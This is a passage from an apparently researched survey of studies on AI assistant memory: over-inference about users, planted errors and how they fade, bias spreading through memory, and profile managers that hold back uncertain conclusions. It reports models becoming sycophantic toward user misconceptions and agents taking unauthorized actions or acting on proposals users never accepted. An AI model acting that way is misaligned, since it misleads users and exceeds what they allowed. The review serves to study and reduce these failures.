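These audits were fairly good at ranking a single model's answers. Given two random answers from Qwen3.6 Plus, one with more over-inference than is typical for that model and one with less, the audit would give the worse answer the higher rate 83% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 58%, where chance would give 50%. Eight of the 12 models reached at least 75%, so an audit could help a developer decide which of a model's answers to check first.

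The audits are a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate of over-inference, 13.0%, but the judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so the judge tended to find more over-inference in models that reported less. The 95% interval, −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero, and the correlation weakens to about −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

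Models probably differ in how strictly they label their own claims, as Sun and colleagues suggest. Kimi K2.5 reported far more over-inference than the judge found, while GPT-4o-mini reported far less. A low self-reported rate is therefore no reason to trust a model, though there is little evidence that it is a bad sign.

### Eight rounds of stored guesses

A small pilot tested what happens when models keep their inferences. Each model started with the three remarks and then received eight more user messages, one per round. After each message, it updated a memory that had separate fields for observed facts, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The table shows the average number of inferred attributes in memory for eight of the 12 models.

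| Model | After round 1 | After round 8 | Average growth per round | Share removed per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 15.2 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 15.0 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 12.7 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 19.0 | 102.5 | 11.9 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0 | 82.0 | 9.9 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 5.2 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 70.4% |
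| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 0.1 | 81.6% |

These are averages over only two simulated users. The prompt also told the models not to remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicted them, so some of the growth came from the instructions. The field for predictions also encouraged guesses. The counts include reasonable inferences, so they don't show how many of GPT-5.5's 125 entries lacked support.

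The differences between models are more informative, because every model had the same prompt. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed 0.4% to 5% of their entries per round. If each model's removal rate stayed constant, an entry from the first round would have a 97% chance of surviving to the eighth with GPT-5.5 and a 70% chance with Qwen3.6 Plus, compared with about 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Caution in a single answer evidently doesn't carry over to memory, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest over-inference rate but stored more than 100 inferences.

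Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it, although the prompt allowed this. In round 2, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the entry in round 7, when the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". This may not be a contradiction, because the user could have visited big cities for work before. With only two users, there may have been few direct contradictions.

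*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test of memory programs, found related problems using 20 simulated users with about 1,500 exchanges each. Every program whose stored entries the researchers could inspect scored below 62% for the accuracy of those entries. Scores were 86% or higher among entries that matched something the program should have stored, so much of the inaccuracy came from extra entries. The programs also missed 37% to 94% of the updates they should have made.

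In some of these conversations, the assistant mentioned something false about the user, who neither confirmed nor denied it. Mem0 stored 43% of these false statements, and MemOS, which otherwise remembered the most, stored 55%. An assistant's guess can therefore enter the user's profile without the user agreeing to it.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, followed this process through 80 conversations with each of 300 simulated users, whose attributes came from US census records. When the assistant suggested or assumed something about a user, the user usually didn't correct it. The assistant then sometimes recorded it in its summaries, even though it had been told to include only what the user had said. If Ana's assistant mentioned her gym membership and she ignored the remark, the membership could end up in her profile.

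Memory also prevented some guesses. In the same simulations, 7.1% of replies contained an unfounded assumption when the assistant could consult its memory, compared with 10.9% when it couldn't. Few of the values it carried over from earlier conversations were wrong, but those that were often went uncorrected, and the model then inferred the same wrong values again from its own record.

A user's refusal to answer could make the model's guesses worse. In runs where the simulated users avoided stating their attributes, Kaneko and colleagues found that after a user declined to discuss health insurance, the model was more likely to guess that the user was uninsured. This made it right more often about uninsured users but wrong more often about insured ones. The same happened with citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income.

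Kaneko and colleagues interrupted this process with a simple instruction, telling two open models not to state or assume a personal attribute, or ask the user to confirm one, unless the user had raised it. The models then mentioned such attributes less often than assistants without memory did, and their answers were just as helpful.

### A user's prejudice in decisions about other people

Memory can also carry a user's opinions into decisions about other people. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models with three memory programs (Mem0, LangMem and Letta) over 100 exchanges. The simulated user asked exam questions, and the researchers embedded up to 30% of them in prejudiced stories. In one kind of story, an older colleague gets confused by new software and a younger one quickly solves the problem.

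Every 20 exchanges, the model scored people from 0 to 100 in scenarios taken from a set of 3,776, which covered nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, age and income. The people in each comparison differed only in the group they belonged to, so a fair model would give all groups the same average score. Ma and colleagues measured unfairness as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. For example, before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1's average salary scores were 56.2 for Asian workers, 51.5 for white workers, 42.3 for Hispanic workers and 39.0 for Black workers, a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

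The table shows how much this measure rose over 80 exchanges when 30% of the questions included a prejudiced story. In the columns marked "with warnings", DeepSeek-V3.1 checked the stored exchanges for bias and attached a warning where it found any.

| Memory program | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1, with warnings | Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Haiku 3, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +5.65 | +2.55 | +0.72 | +0.35 |
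| LangMem | +2.31 | +1.05 | +2.43 | +1.10 |
| Letta | +1.72 | +0.98 | +0.23 | +0.12 |

The choice of memory program and model both made a large difference. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little, and so did Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model. Ma and colleagues think Llama changed little because it is less sensitive to context, which would also make it worse at learning a user's real preferences.

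The researchers also planted one kind of prejudice at a time to see whether it spread. In 70.19% of the combinations, another kind of bias also increased. For example, stories about unreliable poor people often went with lower scores for racial minorities. If the changes were random, about half of the combinations would show an increase, so the spread is real but smaller than it first appears. Prejudice against older people often reduced other biases, perhaps because those stories made the model focus on efficiency.

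This experiment shows that a model may treat a stored complaint as information about a whole group. It doesn't show how fast errors build up in a user's own profile, because the prejudice came from the user and the tests concerned other people. A fixed instruction to ignore prejudice had little effect, reducing the increase for DeepSeek-V3.1 with LangMem from 2.31 to 2.21. The warnings worked better because they identified the specific opinion to discount, but they depended on a capable checker. With Llama 3.2 3B as the checker, the increase for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0 was 6.25, slightly worse than with no warnings.

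## Following one planted error through later turns

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in an assistant's answer and looked for its influence over the next 12 turns. Sun and colleagues had seen stored guesses pile up in their pilot, and Duan and colleagues thought running summaries stopped improving because noise accumulated, but neither study followed a single mistake.

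### Two paths and four versions of each conversation

A wrong answer can affect later turns in two ways. The assistant's program may write it into memory, where the model will read it again. The user may also base their next question on it, and the model's reply will then tend to build on the same mistake.

To separate the two paths, Xiao and colleagues built 144 conversations of 15 turns, with 24 for each of six kinds of information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile facts and routines. At turn 3 they replaced the assistant's answer with a prepared one. They wrote a correct and a wrong form of each prepared answer, which differed in one statement and otherwise matched as closely as possible. They chose separately which form the memory program received and which form the simulated user saw before writing the next question. This gave four versions of every conversation, and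 each continued with its own memory, questions and answers.

Suppose a researcher does this with 20 conversations like Ana's. The correct answer is that she sticks with exercise better in company, and the wrong one is that she does better alone. A few turns later, the researcher counts the conversations in which the assistant relies on the wrong answer. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Form sent to memory | Form shown to the user | Conversations with the wrong claim |
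|---|---|---|---|
| cc | Correct | Correct | 1 of 20 (0.05) |
| ec | Wrong | Correct | 9 of 20 (0.45) |
| ce | Correct | Wrong | 4 of 20 (0.20) |
| ee | Wrong | Wrong | 10 of 20 (0.50) |

Xiao and colleagues define four effects from these averages:

- Total effect = ee − cc = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45
- Memory-path effect = ec − cc = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40
- Question-path effect = ce − cc = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15
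- Interaction effect = total − memory − question = 0.45 − 0.40 − 0.15 = −0.10

Subtracting the clean version removes cases in which the model would have made the claim anyway. The interaction is negative here because in some conversations either path alone would have produced the error, so having both adds little. A positive interaction would mean that the two paths reinforce each other.

### How quickly the influence fades

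The researchers checked for the error in four ways. They looked for it in the memory, and they checked whether the assistant's ordinary answers stated it or relied on it. They also asked a direct question about the fact, called a probe, because the conversation might have moved on to another topic. Finally, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to a prepared wrong answer and a prepared right answer to the probe.

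Two small models of about seven billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, wrote the answers. The table shows the total effect one turn after the error.

| Where the error appeared | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Answer to a probe | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.584 | 0.642 |
| Shift in probability towards the wrong answer | 2.726 bits per token | 1.646 bits per token |

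A shift of 2.726 bits multiplies the relative probability of the wrong answer by about 6.6 per token, and a shift of 1.646 bits multiplies it by about 3.1.

By the twelfth turn, the effect on ordinary answers had fallen to 0.040 for Qwen2.5 and 0.067 for OLMo3, an average loss of about a fifth per turn. Traces in memory and probe answers lasted longer, especially with Qwen2.5, so a model can stop showing an error in conversation but still repeat it when asked. The memory path accounted for most of these traces. The question path was generally weaker, and the interaction was mostly negative or close to zero.

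The curves fall, whereas they would have risen if the errors had compounded. This is good evidence that a mistake in memory doesn't always grow, but it comes from an easier case than a misread preference, because the researchers planted each false statement only once. A model that misreads Ana's remarks may also misread the next similar remark and reintroduce the error. If an error disappears from a fifth of the affected conversations each turn but returns in a tenth of the unaffected ones, it will settle at a third of all conversations (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.2).

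The effect on memory starts at exactly 1 because Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the wrong answer had put the error into memory and the correct answer had not. That left 125 conversations for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo3. The selection doesn't change the first-turn effects on ordinary answers much. They would still be about 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and 0.54 for OLMo3 even if the error had had no effect in the excluded conversations.

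The judge is a larger source of doubt about the exact figures. A larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-32B, played the user, wrote the pairs of answers and decided whether each text contained the error. When GLM-5.2 rejudged all 35,280 texts, it agreed with 91.9% of the decisions but found fewer errors. GPT-5.5, which judged a sample of 900, agreed with GLM-5.2 more often than with the original judge. The true effects may therefore be smaller than reported. With GLM-5.2 as judge, however, the curves kept almost the same shape and the memory path still had the stronger effect.

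### Preferences, plans and the form of storage

With Qwen2.5, errors about preferences lasted longest, mainly through memory. With OLMo3, errors about plans lasted longest, through both memory and the user's later questions. A plan naturally leads to further questions, such as ones about dates or bookings, while a preference can stay in a profile without anyone mentioning it. Errors about constraints, decisions and profile facts generally faded faster or fluctuated. Each category had at most 24 conversations per model, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

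How long the error lasted also depended on the form of memory. The main experiments used a running summary modelled on a system called MemoryBank. A second setup stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three entries that shared the most words with the current question. The error faded steadily from the running summary but stayed in the separate entries. This comparison covers only what the memory contained. A wrong entry about exercise may do no harm when Ana asks for tax advice and the search passes over it, but it will still be there when she next asks about getting fit.

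The error may have faded from the summary simply because newer material displaced it. Xiao and colleagues limited each memory update to 256 tokens, and a dozen more turns had to fit within that limit. They don't report whether true statements from turn 3 survived any better than false ones.

### Rewriting also damages correct memories

Other experiments suggest that true statements fade too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested problem-solving agents that built their memories from correct material. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 visual puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles and revise the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of revision, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

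Stronger models had the same problem. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its own memory.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so prompt length doesn't explain the decline.

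These memories lost detail and also became distorted. Models merged lessons from unrelated problems and dropped the conditions under which each applied. The equivalent mistake in a profile would be to turn "likes light flavours at home" into "likes light flavours". Xiao and colleagues tracked only the error they had planted, so their falling curves would miss new errors of this kind. A single revision of a running summary could remove one false statement and add another.

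Storing exchanges separately avoids this damage. On the puzzles, agents that kept full records of their past attempts reached 76.6%, compared with 43.2% for agents that repeatedly rewrote their lessons. But stored conversations also preserve any mistakes made in them, so an assistant that keeps them needs some way to find and correct those mistakes.

### Repairing the memory or the conversation

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of a correction, using Qwen2.5 and the running summary. Just before the third turn after the error, they restored the memory, the conversation the user was responding to, or both. They averaged the error's remaining effect on probes over the later turns.

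| What they restored | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| The conversation (question path) | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring the memory helped far more than restoring the conversation, as expected from the stronger memory path. The two reductions add up to nearly the reduction from restoring both, so in this test each repair removed a largely separate part of the problem. The top row also shows that, even without any repair, the error's effect had lost most of its strength by the time of the probes, down from 0.944 one turn after the error.

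The researchers could make an ideal repair because they knew which statement was false and what the clean memory looked like. A developer usually has only a complaint about a bad answer. The natural response is to correct that answer in the conversation, but this experiment suggests that most of the error's influence remains if the memory doesn't change.

### Finding where an error began

In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how to trace bad answers back to their source. They recorded every operation in four memory systems as a graph showing what text each operation read and produced. For each of 160 failures, human annotators looked for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming every later operation worked properly.

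Deng and colleagues' analysis of Mem0 includes examples of updates that damaged correct memories. When one user went to two car shows, Mem0 overwrote the record of the first visit with the second. Another entry recorded that a user had bought a tennis racket at a sports shop. After an update, it recorded only that the user was working on their game with a new racket, so the assistant could no longer say where the racket came from. Such errors are hard to notice because the updated entries stay on the right subject. An automatic tool compiled these examples, and Deng and colleagues caution that some of its diagnoses may be slightly inaccurate.

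Even a strong model with the right answer had difficulty locating the fault. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in 18.8% of cases when it read the log in one go, 38.1% when it followed the graph from one operation to the next, and 46.3% when it searched descriptions of the operations. For Mem0, where more of the faults lay in writing and updating memory, following the graph worked best, at 59.2%. People also found the task hard, and some pairs of annotators disagreed on nearly half of their shared cases.

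Even imperfect tracing was useful. Deng and colleagues used it to decide which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite, and Mem0's score on a memory test rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the same procedure rewrote the instructions without information about where the faults were, the score fell to 44.7%.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced failures and planted errors in an assistant that remembers text and images. They first examined 467 ordinary failures, replacing each stage's output with a correct one until the assistant answered correctly. This located the source of 394 of them.

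| Stage where the failure began | Share of the 394 failures |
|---|---|
| Writing the memory | 18% |
| Updating it | 10% |
| Retrieving it | 34% |
| Answering from it | 38% |

In one case, the memory described a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked for photographs of frangipani, the assistant returned the wallflower and cited the faulty record as evidence. Asking a model to support its answer from memory is a weak check because the error may be in the record it cites.

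Jiang and colleagues also planted errors and compared each one with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences of the same record. The planted errors were followed by 267 wrong answers. Restoring the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55, about a fifth of the total, were unrelated to the planted errors because they were chance changes or also occurred after the harmless edit. Xiao and colleagues' results are less likely to include such unrelated mistakes, since they counted repetitions of one specific false statement, which a model is unlikely to produce by accident.

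Planted errors did the most harm when no other record contained the correct fact. If three entries mention that Ana enjoys exercising with others, one bad entry may do little harm. But once a summary has condensed them into a single line, the model has nothing to check that line against if it is wrong.

Studies that trace failures back to their source leave out errors that disappeared without doing harm, so they can't show how often this happens. Xiao and colleagues started from the error and worked forwards, so they could count the harmless errors too. This may be why tracing studies make errors seem more persistent.

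### Memories that keep a misconception and lose the correction

An error can also come from the user, and the way a program extracts memories can then remove the assistant's objection. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. A model then answered a related question. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy, as the share of questions on which the model switched from the right answer to the one the misconception implied.

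| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy on science and medicine | Sycophancy on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, but these lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 55.7%. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) also found a higher average rate of sycophancy with memory (roughly 37.5% to 44.9%) than without it (19.3%).

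The main cause seems to be which parts of the conversation the programs keep. Mem0 extracts memories mostly from what the user says. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view and 42.1% when the assistant had argued against it, so arguing made almost no difference. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant objected.

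Shortening the conversation doesn't have to do this much harm. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's memories with prose summaries of about the same length that recorded who had said what, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Feeding the assistant's messages to Mem0 as if the user had written them lowered the rate to 20.3%, but the resulting memories mixed the misconception and its correction into one confused opinion, which would be a poor basis for a profile.

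The stored memory in these tests may describe the user accurately, since the user did hold the view. The model's mistake is using that view to answer a question about something else, which differs from storing a false entry about what Ana likes. The conversations were also too short to show whether the influence would fade over later turns. The results are still relevant to preference errors, because a user's silence can have the same consequence as a lost objection.

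Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied how assistants later treat proposals that the user never accepted. In one of their 160 scenarios, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking, and the user changes the subject. Weeks later another pitch arrives, and an assistant that has stored the offer as a standing preference will decline it. When Qwen3.8-Flash used Mem0, it acted on 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to Qwen's context raised this to 53%. A separate comparison used paired cases, in which Qwen had to act on an accepted proposal and ask about an ignored one. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal raised the share of pairs it handled correctly from 9% to 34%. A complete record of what the assistant said can therefore do harm if it omits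 how the user responded.

### How real users' questions develop

The question path is the part of Xiao and colleagues' experiment that depends most on the simulated user, who wrote each new question in response to the assistant's last answer. Real users also bring their own habits and new subjects. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined both in 139,535 real chatbot conversations by 7,955 people, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they worded it.

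Regular users typically settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, and they added few afterwards. They kept bringing new subjects, though, with about two new kinds of request for every three conversations. This variety probably weakens the question path over months of use. A wrong answer about exercise may shape Ana's next question, but it is less likely to shape the one she asks a week later about her tax return.

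People also tended to reuse their early wording. Zhu and colleagues followed 13 words and phrases, such as "please", "can you" and "help". People who used one of these in their first five conversations later used it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as people who hadn't. The obvious explanation is that some people are more polite than others. The association remained strong after Zhu and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences statistically. But a person's first five conversations already reflect how that person writes, so we can't tell from these data whether early use caused the later habit.

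Habits were not fixed, either. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again.

Habits of phrasing may reveal little about what people want, so inferring preferences from them is risky. Someone who happened to type curt commands in their first week may still type them a year later, even if they would prefer fuller answers.

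## Holding back uncertain conclusions with a profile manager

A wrong profile entry is hard to repair because someone first has to notice the error and trace it. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, tried instead to keep doubtful conclusions out of the profile. Their system, the Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Profile Manager (UAPM), is a small language model that updates a user's profile as new behaviour arrives. When the evidence fits more than one conclusion, it can postpone deciding.

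### Three stores and a drawing guide

UAPM keeps three short texts about each user. The first is a profile of well-supported conclusions, each marked as general or situational. The separate model that makes the predictions or writes the answers reads only this profile.

The second text is a buffer of possible readings that the evidence hasn't settled. It lists the evidence for and against each one and what would settle it. The third is a rulebook that the manager writes for this particular user, covering things such as how much evidence it needs before it changes the profile. The manager may need only two consistent ratings for one user but more than three for another.

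In the paper's example, a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide 3 out of 5. If the profile manager updates immediately, it records that the user is losing interest in fantasy, and the answering model will predict a low rating for the next fantasy novel. If it waits, it leaves the profile unchanged and keeps two explanations in the buffer: the user may be tiring of fantasy, or may just not care for drawing guides. The user then gives a fantasy novel 5 and another drawing guide 3. These ratings favour the second explanation, so the manager can now record that the user rates drawing guides lower. A manager that had updated immediately could still correct the profile, but only after at least one bad prediction.

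In the Amazon data that Kim and colleagues used, 6.3% of all book ratings are low ratings for a genre that the user usually rates highly. After 64% of these low ratings, the user gives the same genre at least 4 out of 5 again within the next ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating therefore carries some information, but it usually doesn't mean the user has lost interest in the genre.

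A rough calculation suggests how often a low rating reflects a lasting change of taste. If a high rating follows 78% of one-off low ratings but never follows a lasting change, lasting changes would account for 18% of the low ratings (the 14-point difference divided by 78). If users whose taste had changed still returned to a high rating half as often as others, the share would be 36%. In both cases, an immediate update would be wrong more often than right.

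By contrast, recording a new interest at once would usually be right, at least in the weak sense that the user comes back to it. When users applied a movie tag for the first time, they used it again later 63% of the time, compared with 77% for familiar tags.

### Training with hindsight

Training a profile manager to hold back uncertain conclusions is hard. The obvious reward is the improvement in the next prediction, but putting an uncertain conclusion in the buffer leaves the profile unchanged, so it receives no reward. Kim and colleagues therefore trained UAPM on recorded behaviour, where they already knew what each user did next.

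Training started with two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The much stronger GPT-6.1-sol wrote example updates for both. One copy, the student, learned to update the profile from what the user had done so far. The other, the teacher, was also given everything the user did afterwards.

The student then practised writing its own updates. At each word, the teacher used its knowledge of the user's later behaviour to estimate which words should come next, and training moved the student's choices towards those estimates. Training gave equal weight to these estimates and to a reward for better predictions at the next step. In the drawing-guide case, a teacher that knows about the later 5-star novel should favour the buffer over an entry about lost interest. Over many such cases, the student can learn which kinds of evidence tend to mislead, and apply this to users whose future behaviour is unknown.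 The researchers told the teacher not to write facts that only the later behaviour revealed, since the student couldn't have known them.

Hindsight helped, since the student did worse on all three of the study's tasks when the teacher had no access to later behaviour. The fully trained student also outperformed GPT-6.1-sol, which had the same instructions and three stores.

### Results on ratings, tags and questions

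The first task was to predict how users would rate books, and the second was to predict which of 15 tags they would give a movie. The third was to answer, given only the title, questions posted on StackExchange. An LLM judge scored these answers from 0 to 1 by how well they met the needs stated in the full question. The tests covered 50 users for books, 77 for movies and 50 for questions.

| What the answering model read about the user | Average error in book ratings | Movie tags correct | Answer score |
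|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.743 | 46.1% | 0.398 |
| Best competing method of the same length | 0.594 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
| UAPM profile, no buffer or rulebook | 0.596 | 48.2% | 0.383 |
| UAPM profile, buffer only | 0.604 | 48.5% | 0.397 |
| UAPM profile, rulebook only | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| UAPM profile, buffer and rulebook | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| Full history | 0.571 | 51.9% | 0.443 |

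UAPM's gains over the best competitor are small, though the best competitor was a different method on each task. The full history still worked better for books and questions, but it used about 9 to 24 times as much text as the profile. Kim and colleagues trained each version of UAPM only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The buffer and rulebook helped much more together than separately. Using only the buffer made predictions of book ratings slightly worse than using neither. Kim and colleagues suggest that a buffer needs rules for when to act on its contents, and that the rules need somewhere to store uncertain conclusions. On movie tags, a single unstructured notepad of the same total size gave about half the benefit, so extra space explains only part of the improvement. Swapping a user's rulebook for someone else's lowered performance on every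 task, which suggests that the rules capture something about the individual.

Kim and colleagues also looked at the predictions that followed ambiguous events, such as a low rating for a favourite genre or a first question in a new community. After such ratings, the buffer reduced the average error for books from 0.719 to 0.687, about three times its overall benefit. For movie tags, the benefit was no larger than it was overall.

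Most readings in the buffer remained unresolved. On the book task, the manager added 942 readings and moved only 21 of them directly into the profile, and 78.5% were still in the buffer when the data ended. The buffered readings were still of some use, since about 15% of changes to the profile cited a buffer entry as evidence. But each user had only 105 interactions, and a buffer that covers years of use would need some way to discard old unresolved readings.

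None of these tasks involves conversation with an assistant. A star rating is a clear reaction to a known book, and UAPM receives the true rating after every prediction. An assistant that suggests a gym to Ana may never learn whether she went. Her remarks are also harder to interpret than a number, and some may be about other people. The results support the idea of holding back uncertain conclusions, but they don't show how much this would improve a profile built from chat.

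### Several beliefs with probabilities

UAPM withholds uncertain conclusions from the answering model. BeliefMem, presented in *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead stores several candidate conclusions with their probabilities and shows them all to the model. In the paper's example, an agent finds that an online service keeps timing out. If its memory records only that the service has failed, the agent avoids the service and never discovers that the fault was temporary. It may try again if its memory also includes a temporary fault as a possible explanation. Similarly, an assistant that has recorded that Ana trains alone won't suggest a class, so it won't see how she reacts to one.

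When new evidence supports a conclusion that has probability p, BeliefMem raises the probability to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a limit of 0.99, where d is a language model's estimate of the evidence's strength. Suppose each of Ana's remarks about her runs has a strength of 0.7. Three remarks in favour of company raise the probability that she prefers company to 0.7, 0.91 and then 0.973. If a fourth remark favours solitude, BeliefMem adds the conclusion that she prefers solitude at 0.7 and, by a fixed rule, cuts the probability that she prefers company to 0.25, so one remark outweighs the previous three. By Bayes' rule, if each remark is right 70% of the time, the probability that she prefers company would still be about 84%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

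BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, which tests how well a system answers questions about long conversations. Mem0 scored 35.2 in the same experiment and 41.0 in its own published results. When BeliefMem kept only the most likely conclusion, its score fell to 22.6. That drop probably overstates the value of keeping alternatives, because Mem0 also stores single conclusions and scored much higher. In a simulated household, BeliefMem corrected planted errors nearly twice as often as a memory system that kept single conclusions.

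*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to user preferences, with an update closer to Bayes' rule. It keeps five weighted descriptions of what the user may want. When the user picks one of several replies, a model estimates how likely that choice would be under each description, and the program multiplies each description's weight by its estimate. One odd choice therefore weakens a well-supported description but doesn't necessarily overturn it. If a description keeps explaining choices across different topics, HyperTrace gradually applies it more widely.

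The researchers tested HyperTrace on 50 users from PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot replies. After 20 interactions it predicted 61.4% of choices, compared with 54.4% for a regularly updated list of preferences. For 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%.

Kim and colleagues didn't compare UAPM with BeliefMem or HyperTrace. Showing doubts to the answering model lets it hedge or offer options for both possibilities, but Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that models often ignore such doubts. In one experiment, five models decided on access requests using an outdated record. Marking the record "unverified" cut wrong decisions from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Tentative wording was more reliable. Adding "probably" to a false claim that someone was an administrator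 cut wrong approvals from 81% to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. Withholding uncertain conclusions may therefore be safer for weaker models.

### Labels for statements and guesses

A simpler option is to store every conclusion at once and label it as stated by the user or inferred. Memory programs often lose this distinction. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from another source, such as an assistant's suggestion. They tested 49 combinations of models and memory instructions. In 48 of them, at least one claim from another source was stored with more authority than its source justified, for example as the user's own decision. On average, this happened to 17.8% of such claims, while another 8.2% were stored with their original status.

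Without source labels, an agent took the unauthorized action in 16.9% of cases. When the system automatically labelled each memory with its source and kept the label, the rate fell to zero, and success on authorized tasks stayed at about 40%.

Labels must also survive later rewriting. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two Claude models heavily compress notes that contained uncertain claims. With Haiku 4.5, the uncertainty survived 30.3% of the time when it had its own labelled field and 14.4% when it was a remark in brackets. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. A separate field clearly helps, but even with one, Sonnet lost the uncertainty in over 40% of cases. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a stricter design that stores inferences separately from facts tied to their sources.

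An "inferred" label doesn't show whether the inference is sound, since it would apply equally to a conclusion based on one drawing guide and one based on thirty novels. The model must also identify its own guesses to label them, and audits by Sun and colleagues suggest that some models do this poorly.

### Asking the user

Probabilities and labels record a doubt, but the user can often resolve it in a sentence. A buffer entry that notes what would settle the doubt could easily be turned into a question, but UAPM never asks one. Models rarely ask useful questions unprompted, though they can be trained to. Zhang and colleagues trained PersonalAgent to ask when the profile contains nothing relevant to a request. On conversations that lacked the necessary information, it scored 68.4%, compared with 54.2% for the best alternative.

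Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied how to choose questions when an assistant can ask only five. Their system, CAPE, learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the whole profile, including preferences it hasn't asked about, and then picks another informative question. In one example, CAPE asks two users whether they like a conversational tone. The first says yes and is asked about humour, while the second says no and is asked about formal definitions. CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences. A model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

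On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer based on the user's true profile, CAPE averaged 80.8 and the reinforcement-learning model 68.5. Assuming average preferences for every user, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5. Asking five questions therefore added only about five points on average, though it should help more for people with unusual preferences. Choosing questions based on earlier answers, rather than at random, saved about one question.

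The users were simulated, and they answered consistently on a fixed scale. CAPE also doesn't keep what it learns after a session ends. A long-term assistant would need to store the answers and detect when they no longer apply.

### Letting users edit the profile

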